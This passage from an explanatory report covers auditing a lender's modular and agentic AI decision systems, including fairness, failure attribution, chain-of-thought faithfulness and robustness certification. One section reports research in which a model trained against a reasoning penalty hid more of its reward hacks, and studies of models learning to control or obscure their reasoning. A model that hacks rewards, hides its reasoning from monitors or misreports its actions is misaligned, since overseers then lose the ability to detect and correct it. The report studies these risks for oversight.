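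This argument is good if the aim is an accurate model that accepts corrections, but weaker if the concepts are supposed to be the reasons for a decision. If the lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of a disposable income of £150, and that figure also encodes the applicant's neighbourhood, the applicant can't challenge the use of the neighbourhood because the lender didn't mention it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model may learn shortcuts that violate fairness, but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general. That may be true, but the problem is more serious for a lender that chose a modular design in order to show its reasons. When the list of concepts is too short, the lender should add the missing concept under its own name, or at least state that the decision also uses other information.

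### The cost in accuracy

Developers have long assumed that inspectable steps make a model less accurate. The retinal system lost nothing. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the knee models did about as well as a standard network, while for birds the error rate rose from 17.5% to between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on the training method. Alshami and colleagues' results, from six newer and older designs, show that the cost has not gone away but depends heavily on the task:

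| Dataset | Concepts passed on as yes or no | Concepts passed on as richer values | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

The designs in the yes-or-no column showed almost no leakage. For birds, they were about as accurate as the standard network, but on PartImageNet they were almost useless, because 40 parts aren't enough to distinguish 158 classes. The richer values recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but mostly through leakage.

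The yes-or-no models still lost at least 19 points on Pascal-Part, even though it has four times as many concepts as classes. Alshami and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how hard such models are to train.

A developer can estimate the loss in accuracy before building the full model by training a simple classifier on the true concept values. If the classifier does badly, no concept bottleneck model that relies only on those concepts will do well. The lender is well placed, because people have judged loans from a few named quantities for decades.

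Concepts can also help when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto one type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network was wrong 63% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Several species share a wing colour, so the concept models had seen each colour against many backgrounds during training.

### Fair modules in an unfair system

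Testing each module for fairness does not show that the system is fair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove this for several ways of combining decisions. In one of their examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a check. In group A, half of the people are certain to pass and the other half have a 50% chance. The average is 75% in both groups, so the check looks fair. The results change when each person faces two such checks, with independent outcomes:

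| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one check | 75% | 75% |
| Passes at least one of two | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Passes both | 62.5% | 56.25% |

The middle row is Dwork and Ilvento's case, and could describe people who apply to two lenders and need only one loan. Dwork and Ilvento regard this gap as partly a technicality, because a second chance brings everyone's prospects closer together. The last row follows from the same arithmetic and is closer to a modular system in which an affordability module and a fraud module must both approve an applicant. Requiring both approvals favours group A and pushes individual prospects further apart, because the weaker half of group A now has a 25% chance of passing while the stronger half is still certain to pass.

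Modules can also interfere with each other when they compete. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A grocery service that always outbids the employer wants to reach the first person 50% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The first person then sees the job advertisement 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8) and the second 72% (0.9 × 0.8), although the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for choosing between competing bids prevents this in general. As a remedy, they propose picking one advertiser at random before anyone bids, but fewer people then see an advertisement.

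If the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement, it may bid more for women in general. Women may then see it as often as men on average, while mothers, whom the grocery service most wants to reach, still hardly ever see it. The employer might not find out, because it may not be allowed to ask who has children.

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied systems that filter people in stages, such as hiring in which a company first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They found that if qualified people from two groups have equal chances of passing each stage, they have equal chances of being hired. But "qualified" has to mean qualified for the job at both stages. A company that treats everyone with a good résumé equally may still reject capable candidates who never had help writing one.

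The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its first module passes 90% of the applicants with complete paperwork in each group and rejects everyone else. If 80% of reliable borrowers in the first group have complete paperwork, but only 50% in the second do, the module passes 72% of reliable borrowers in the first group and 45% in the second. Later modules can't reinstate the people it rejected. The lender should therefore judge every stage by what happens to people who would repay, as far as its data allow, and also compare the groups' final outcomes.

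### Searching for modules in a trained network

People designed all the modules described so far. Researchers also search for modules in networks that nobody divided into parts. This is harder because there is no agreed definition of what a part should do, so they must infer it from examples.

Koh and colleagues tried a modest version of this, looking for their concepts inside standard networks that had not been trained on them. For birds, the concepts they recovered were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the concept bottleneck models. Recovering a concept accurately would not have shown that the network used it, and they had no clear way to test this by changing that concept alone.

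Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the pieces so that each word the model processes needs as few of them as possible, and so that removing the rest, in any combination, changes the output as little as possible. During training, an automatic search repeatedly looked for the combinations whose removal would change the output most.

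The researchers ended up with about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs about 205 of them at any one position in a text. Many have a recognisable function, such as responding to certain forms of the verb "to be". The researchers also edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions, which is some evidence that they had understood those pieces correctly.

The decomposition is still only approximate. When the researchers kept the pieces that mattered for each word and removed or weakened the rest, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training. When they searched for damaging removals, the model still wrote partly sensible text after 20 search steps, but after 160 its predictions had little in common with the original's. The model has 67 million weights, while the language models that companies use have billions. An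 auditor could not yet rely on a claim that a decision used only certain pieces, because removing the supposedly irrelevant ones can still change the result.

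## Tracing decisions through systems built from language-model steps

Many current AI systems consist of a series of language-model calls. One call breaks the task into pieces, others search for documents, query databases or run code, and another writes the result. An agent is a model that chooses its own actions and uses such tools. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), agents also work with other agents and may operate in high-stakes fields such as financial services. These systems are less modular than they look. People can read the text that passes between the steps, but the steps have no fixed definitions, and the same task may take 8 steps on one run and 15 on the next.

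Suppose the lender replaces its three modules with four agents. The first plans which checks to make, the second fetches bank statements and the credit file, the third calculates disposable income, and the fourth compares the results with the lending policy and drafts a decision. Processing an application takes about 20 steps.

### What to record at each step

For the applicant who scored 57, a useful record of the seventh step might look like this:

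| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent, model version and time | Income agent, version 4.2, 10:31:07 |
| Exact input | Instructions, plus "income £1,300 a month after rent" (step 3), "rent £700" and "debt repayments £450" (step 5) |
| Tool call | Calculator: 1,300 − 700 − 450 |
| Raw result | 150 |
| Text passed on | "Disposable income is £150 a month" |
| Written reasoning | "I need to subtract rent and debts from income" |

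The mistake is easy to find here because the input describes the income as "after rent" and the calculator call subtracts the rent again. The record must also keep the tool's raw result separate from the text passed on, since a model can misreport that result. An analyst can use the step numbers in the input to trace a wrong figure back to its origin.

As with retrieved documents, the lender should save the web pages an agent read, not only their addresses. When an agent fails to find a fact on a website, an investigator can then tell whether the page lacked the fact or the agent overlooked it.

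### Why long chains need checks along the way

If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time, and mistakes occur independently, all 20 are right in only 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). With 100 steps, the figure falls to 13%. For 95% of 20-step runs to be free of mistakes, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Even an imperfect check after each step helps a great deal. If it catches and corrects four out of five mistakes, each step ends up right 99.6% of the time, and 92% of runs contain no mistake. Many of these checks don't need AI. For example, ordinary software can confirm that every figure in the draft decision appears in some tool's raw result.

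Real mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose four-fifths of applications are easy, and the agents get every step right on them. On the rest, mostly from self-employed people, they get each step right 90% of the time. The average accuracy per step is still 98%, and 82% of all runs now contain no mistake, but only 12% of runs on the hard applications do. So the lender should measure accuracy per step separately for different kinds of applicant.

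### Finding the step that went wrong

After a failure, somebody has to find the step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems, to test whether language models can do this. An algorithm built most of these systems by assembling a team of agents for each question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. Another system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose logs run from 5 to 130 steps.

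They define the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming that later steps then adapt correctly. This is the substitution test from modular systems, except that three experts applied it by reading the logs. The work took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, using three methods. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the right answer to the original question:

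| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The study's main accuracy figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than guessing at naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent usually acts several times in a log, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

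The model also did worse when it was not given the right answer to the original question. On the short logs, when reading one step at a time, it found the right step 25.5% of the time with the answer and 15.3% without it, below the 19.1% for guessing. A lender investigating a complaint often doesn't have the right answer. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

Newer models do better, but still not well enough. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three 2026 models, reading logs one step at a time, found the right step between 11% and 32% of the time on Who&When and TraceElephant, a later dataset. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a specialised method that models how a mistake spreads through later steps. It had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When. It held up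 relatively well on long logs, but named the right agent less often on some of them. Every method compared was still much worse at finding the right step than at finding the right agent.

Some of the apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some cases in a newer version of the dataset have several acceptable answers, and it also counts predictions within one or three steps of the official answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several judgements about which steps caused a failure instead of using only one. But experts were unsure about at most 30% of cases, while the methods miss the step more than two-thirds of the time, so this uncertainty can't explain all the misses.

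These methods are more useful for maintenance than for explaining one decision. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failures. A lender could use failure counts for each agent to decide which one to improve first, but it shouldn't tell an applicant that step 7 caused a refusal just because a language model picked that step out of the log.

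An analyst can test whether an error in one step caused a decision by correcting that step and rerunning everything after it. Since language models may answer differently each time, the analyst needs many reruns with the correction and as many without it. Suppose a system refused a loan after one step got the applicant's income wrong. If the system approves the loan in 18 of 20 reruns with the corrected income and 3 of 20 with the original one, the income error explains most of the refusal. If the uncorrected reruns had also led to approval 17 times, the original refusal would have been mostly due to chance.

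### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can differ from how the model actually reached its answer, even though it looks like the best possible record of the decision.

An analyst can test this by editing the text. Suppose the fourth agent writes "disposable income is £150, below the £300 minimum, so refuse". The analyst changes £150 to £850, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model still refuses, the income figure was probably not the reason. The analyst can also remove a sentence, or cut the reasoning off halfway and ask for an answer immediately. If the answer never changes, the model may have reached it before writing the rest.

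Neither test is conclusive. A model may detect that £850 contradicts the bank statement and revert to the original figure without reporting it. If the applicant also has a recent default that is enough for a refusal by itself, the edit won't change the outcome even though the model used the income.

Another approach is to isolate the steps. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model split a question into subquestions, answer each one in a separate context, and then combine the answers. Separate contexts make it harder for the model to decide on a conclusion first and fit the intermediate answers to it. Of the methods they compared, this one produced the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers. Having the model write its subquestions and answers in a single context ranked in the middle on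 both measures. The experiments covered four tasks and one model, which is now very old, so the size of the trade-off may be different today. There is still reason to expect some loss of accuracy because, as with concept leakage, a barrier that keeps out hidden influences can also keep out information that the answer needs.

Reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from it. In one type of test, they changed the task in a way that altered the model's behaviour, then checked whether the reasoning showed why. Other tests checked whether it showed how the model solved the problem, or whether the result had a certain property, such as being harmful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning worked better than reading only actions and outputs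 in almost every setting, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Chance can distort the first type of test, because a model's answer may change even when the task does not. When Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their test sets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, they added a filter for cases where this noise dominates.

### How training changes what models write

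Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what can happen when training penalises a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that scores well in training without doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run. But the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common.

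The first figure counts words, although people have summarised it as a 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the typical features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the training by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

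In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, although one small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a production model.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied two properties that could make written reasoning less informative. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, because a model that doesn't need the text can leave out important steps. The other is controllability, or how well a model can change the way it reasons in writing when told to, because such a model could also hide things.

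The first property improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, before any training in reasoning, and also with some changes in architecture. The second could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies, since a model that can hide something may not do so. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as the models become more intelligent.

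Earlier findings were more reassuring. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that among open-weight models this ability fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. The November result suggests that this depends on the kind of training. The ability also differs widely between developers' models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

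The British institute has seen the same trend in models it tests before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. They tried it on three models that had been deliberately trained to make their reasoning less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. However, reasoning that predicts an answer may not have caused it, so a lender would still want to run the editing tests on a model trained this way.

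### Which records deserve more trust

Suppose the fourth agent writes "I checked the credit file and found two missed payments". If the credit bureau's server has no record of a query, the agent did not check the file, however convincing the sentence is. The lender can rank its records by how much they depend on the model's own account:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
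| Tool call and raw result, logged by the tool | The agent made the query and got this answer | Whether the answer affected the decision |
| Exact text sent to the next step | What that step could have used | What it did use |
| Reasoning written before the answer | Possible reasons, which an analyst can test | Whether they are complete, or had any effect |
| Explanation written afterwards | How the model accounts for the decision when asked | How the model reached it |

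The first two records deserve this trust only if software outside the agents' control writes them, because a log that an agent can edit is no more reliable than the agent's own account.

Written reasoning is more useful when it mentions a problem than when it doesn't. If an agent writes that it guessed the applicant's rent, for example, the lender should investigate. The lender learns much less when the reasoning mentions no guess, because by the end of Google's training run the model's reasoning left out more than a third of its hacks.

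Tool logs are not enough by themselves either, because they show what an agent did but not what it was trying to do. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring typically involves one AI agent reviewing both another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The lender should keep both kinds of record and use the logs to check the reasoning. Before it tells the applicant that a disposable income of £150 caused the refusal, it should find that figure in the calculator's log and rerun the decision with the correct figure.

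## Designing and running robustness tests

Rerunning an application with the correct income can explain one refusal. The lender also needs to predict how its system will treat future applications, and robustness testing can help. Some of these applications will contain typing errors, come from new kinds of customer or be designed to deceive the system.

### Writing the claim first

The tester starts with a robustness claim, such as the lender's claim that at least 99% of decisions stay the same when the tester rounds incomes to the nearest £10. The lender has to state exactly which version of the model and which applications the claim covers, such as version 7 and this year's 10,000 applications.

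A robustness claim should state whether it covers the model or the whole system. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that failures can come from interactions between components as well as from the model. If the credit bureau's server goes down and the lender's software records the missing debts as zero, a model that passes every rounding test would still approve people with large debts. The claim should also list what the tester left out and why. If it covers deliberate attacks, it needs a threat model, which states what the tester assumes the attacker knows and can do.

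These recommendations come from an October 2026 review by Owotogbe and colleagues, who drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents' comments led to a 44th requirement, that auditors identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. This requirement is especially relevant to a lender that buys its model.

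The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because only 8.3% of the people invited responded and few practitioners would disagree that an audit should document its limitations. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. The lender can use them to check for omissions, but following them may not produce a good audit.

### Kinds of change

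Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted several kinds of test from software engineering for models that process language. These include the invariance test, which makes a change that should not affect the result, and the directional test, which makes a change that should move the result in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make a model rate the message as more positive. Neither test requires knowing the right answer for each case, so both suit a lender that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who used their method wrote twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs.

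A model that refuses everybody would pass every invariance test, so the lender needs directional tests too. The usual one for loans checks monotonicity. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives a formal definition, which for income amounts to

score(income, other inputs) ≤ score(higher income, same other inputs)

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that monotonicity helps a lender justify its decisions, since the lender can say that somebody got a larger loan because of a higher income. The tester should tolerate small movements in the wrong direction, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they ignored those of up to 0.1.

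Distribution shift is harder to simulate by editing applications, because many things change together when interest rates rise. The tester can instead use real loans from a year when rates rose. Missing data also tend to come in groups. If the bureau's server goes down, all its figures disappear at once, so deleting them one at a time would be a poor test.

In a worst-case test, the tester searches for the most damaging change within a limit. The search should cover only what an attacker could alter. For example, an applicant can lie about income on the form but can't easily edit the bureau's records.

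The lender's test plan might look like this:

| Kind of change | What the tester does | Expected result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless noise | Rounds every income to the nearest £10 | Same decision | 99% of applications |
| Harmless rewording | Swaps two neighbouring letters in the applicant's text | Same decision | 99% of texts |
| Known direction | Raises income by 10% and changes nothing else | Score does not fall | No fall of more than half a point |
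| Distribution shift | Scores loans from a year when interest rates rose | Defaulters still rank as riskier | AUC of at least 0.70 |
| Missing data | Deletes all the credit bureau's figures | System passes the case to a loan officer | Every application |
| Worst case | Searches for the most damaging change of up to £50 in stated income | Same decision | Every applicant who scored below 58 or above 62 |

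Only the distribution-shift test needs to know who repaid.

### Choosing changes that should not matter

An invariance test is reliable only if the tester correctly judges that the change is irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues' examples show how easy it is to misjudge changes in word order. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" means the same if the names trade places, but "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" does not. A tester who swapped names automatically would count it as a failure when a model correctly treated the two versions of the second question as different.

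Some differences are visible only to people who know the field. "Made redundant" and "dismissed" may look like synonyms to a software tester, but a loan officer knows that "dismissed" can imply misconduct. The lender should therefore have at least two loan officers judge the changes independently, before anyone sees how the system responded, and should drop any change they disagree about.

Suppose the tester produces 500 rewordings of applicants' explanations, and the system changes its decision on 40 of them, or 8%. The loan officers read all 500 pairs and find that 60 rewordings altered the meaning, including 30 of the 40 that changed the decision. On the other 440 pairs, the system changed only 10 decisions, or 2.3%. If the officers had read only the 40 pairs with changed decisions, they would have missed the other 30 rewordings that altered the meaning. In some of those, the system may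 have made the opposite error, ignoring a fact that should have changed its decision.

Even a harmless change will flip some decisions if the system has a cut-off. Rounding to the nearest £10 changes an income by at most £5. When the analyst corrected the refused applicant's disposable income from £150 to £850, the score rose by 9 points, so a £5 change would move it by about 0.06 points. If about 200 of the 10,000 applicants fall within each one-point band near the cut-off of 60, only about 26 are close enough for rounding to matter. It would therefore be unreasonable to require every decision to stay the same, but the 100 flips that the lender's claim allows look generous. If 90 decisions flipped, the claim would hold, but the tester should find out why the model is so sensitive to a few pounds.

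### How many tests are enough

Suppose the tester draws 300 applications at random and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be even smaller. The lender can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

To rule out a failure rate p with the same confidence, the lender needs at least

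n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

clean tests. The approximation is known as the rule of three. A single failure raises the number by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

The lender receives 10,000 applications a year, so it would need at least three years of applications to run the number of tests in the last row. It also has to set the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before testing begins. A tester who keeps adding tests after each failure until the result looks acceptable has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad system.

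The formula gives the minimum number of independent tests. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser sensors that detect objects, applies it to "units", each a frame or recorded sequence that the test treats as one independent draw. Tests that software generates from templates can easily fail to be independent. For example, a tester could combine 12 months with 25 reasons in the sentence "I missed a payment in [month] because [reason]" and get 300 texts. But if the system handles that sentence well, it may pass all 300 and still fail on other ways of explaining a missed payment.

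Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change someone's estimate of a system's failure rate. If a manager considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, 520 tests without a failure lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%, so a test of this size is useful for common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

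Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true at the higher pair of rates, but one failure in 520 tests would also favour the lower rate, since a system with a 1% failure rate would usually fail about five times.

### Attackers and untested conditions

These bounds hold only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Suppose one in 100,000 possible applications contains an odd combination of answers that gets any applicant approved. A random sample of 30,000 would miss it 74% of the time. A fraudster who discovers the combination can use it in every application, and the system will fail on all of them. The bounds also don't cover new conditions. If interest rates rise and the mix of applicants changes, a random sample of last year's applications no longer represents the current ones.

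Searching for failures is more efficient than random testing if the search succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Random testing would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much if unsafe systems fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. But if the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt lowers the odds by only a third.

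The lender will rarely know these percentages, but it can estimate them roughly. It can plant weaknesses in some copies of its model and count how many the search finds, then run the search on copies without planted weaknesses and count how often it raises an alarm.

Even a good search covers only the attacks it tries. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that researchers later broke many defences that had withstood earlier attacks. This is the main reason to want a mathematical guarantee, which covers every change to the input within a stated limit, including those nobody has thought of.

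### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing turns almost any classifier into one with such a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If there are two possible decisions, and the model gives the winning one to a share p of the noisy copies, no change to the input smaller than

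R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

To see why, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the original input, with 99% of it in the region where the model refuses the loan. Changing the input moves the whole cloud. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the refusal region ends at a straight boundary directly across the cloud's path. For 99% of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the centre. Until the centre reaches it, more than half of the copies are still refused, and the vote stays the same.

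Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. Suppose the lender rescales its inputs so that one unit equals one standard deviation among applicants, which for monthly income is £1,000. A radius of 0.58 then covers a change of up to £580 in income if nothing else changes. If all 40 inputs change by the same amount, the radius covers a change of only about 0.09 units in each (0.58/√40), or £92 for income. The method works better for amounts of money than for postcodes, which have no natural scale on which to add noise.

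Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. This limits the radius to about 0.95 with σ = 0.25, even if all 100,000 copies agree. If neither answer clearly wins, the procedure abstains, and the lender could send the application to a loan officer.

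More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the information the model needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got these results with the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | σ | Correct | Correct and guaranteed at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

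A radius of 1.0 is small for a photograph. It lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### What a certified radius does not promise

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model. If the lender certifies the smoothed system but then runs the original model once per application to save time, it loses the guarantee.

The guaranteed decision may also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is correct. An applicant who lied enough to get a loan could still receive a certificate for the approval. They add that someone who can see the certificates can use them to plan an attack, because they can rule out inputs too close to the original to change the answer.

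A certified radius covers only changes that are small by the distance measure it uses. A person would barely notice a slight rotation of a photograph, but it changes many pixels by a lot, so the certificate is unlikely to cover it.

A larger radius isn't always better, either. At the rate calculated earlier, £580 more disposable income adds about 7 points, which would be enough to approve the applicant who was refused with a score of 57. If a certificate showed that such an increase could not change the refusal, the model would be giving too little weight to income. Before asking for a guarantee, the lender should decide how large a change ought to be irrelevant.

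If the lender knows that an honest applicant's figures could be wrong by at most £50, a certificate covering £50 rules out one cause of a changed decision. The lender has to justify the £50 separately, because it can't be derived from the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates provide more "security theater" than security, but they go too far in arguing that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate.

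### Certifying large models in 2026

Other methods calculate limits on what a network can output over a whole range of inputs, without using noise. They divide the range into smaller pieces when the limits are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property in question or by finding a counterexample. The runner-up, which two developers wrote in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

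The competition's problems included monotonicity and one type of distribution shift, in which another network generated slanted versions of handwritten digits. The lender's network has 48,200 weights, which is well within the competition's range, so the lender may be able to prove some of its directional claims instead of testing them. A proof covering all 40 inputs at once could still be too slow. The tools also need checking, because eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once and one early-stage tool did it 955 times.

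The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the problems set for it involved changing only one pixel. The problem set devoted to vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, used two networks with at most 76,000 parameters each. Some larger networks in the competition also contained transformers, but only four or five of their inputs could vary. The text classifier had about 4,000 parameters. Its inputs were sentences that a separate language model had converted into 30 numbers, and the tools did not verify that conversion.

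Smoothing can handle larger models but doesn't transfer easily to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that language models read units from a fixed vocabulary, so it isn't possible to add a small amount of bell-curve noise to their input. Researchers have tried masking random words instead, but *CluCERT* (2025) notes that this means running the language model many times, which takes a lot of computation.

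Long answers also make robustness harder to guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, points out that changing one word of an answer affects all the words after it. Many differently worded answers may also be acceptable, so a guarantee that the wording stays the same would be too strict. For models that handle both images and text, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that guarantees mostly apply to separate components, and that certifying the whole system is still difficult.

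Researchers can offer narrower guarantees for language models. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt will follow a given rule. *Lumos* (2025) draws random prompts from a stated distribution and calculates a confidence interval, much like the bounds for the lender's random tests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful outputs that are so rare that ordinary sampling usually finds none, and proves a minimum probability for them. This can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the true probability may be higher than the minimum.

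For the box where applicants describe their circumstances, the lender could therefore put an upper limit on the probability that one exact text leads to a refusal, or estimate how often a random rewording changes the decision. It cannot yet prove that no harmless rewording would change the decision.

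## What robustness tests have revealed about models and what they miss

Even without a proof, the lender can learn from a test the model fails. If a decision changes when a tester adds typing errors to an applicant's text, spelling influenced the decision, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers have used such tests to find dependencies that ordinary accuracy figures did not show. The tests have also missed problems, and some apparent failures came from the tests rather than the models.

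### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on new cases that resemble the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much this test can miss. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting values of the weights.

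On ordinary test photographs, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, nearly all the copies scored between 75.7% and 76.1% on the ordinary photographs and between about 15% and 24.5% on the pixelated ones.

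A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. Copies of an image model from 2020, each trained from different random values, had presumably learned slightly different mixtures of visual cues, which worked equally well until pixelation destroyed some of those cues. Similarly, a stress test of models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients flipped decisions for different patients depending on the copy. The 2020 image models are long out of date, but developers still start training from random values.

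### When the choice between equal models decides a case

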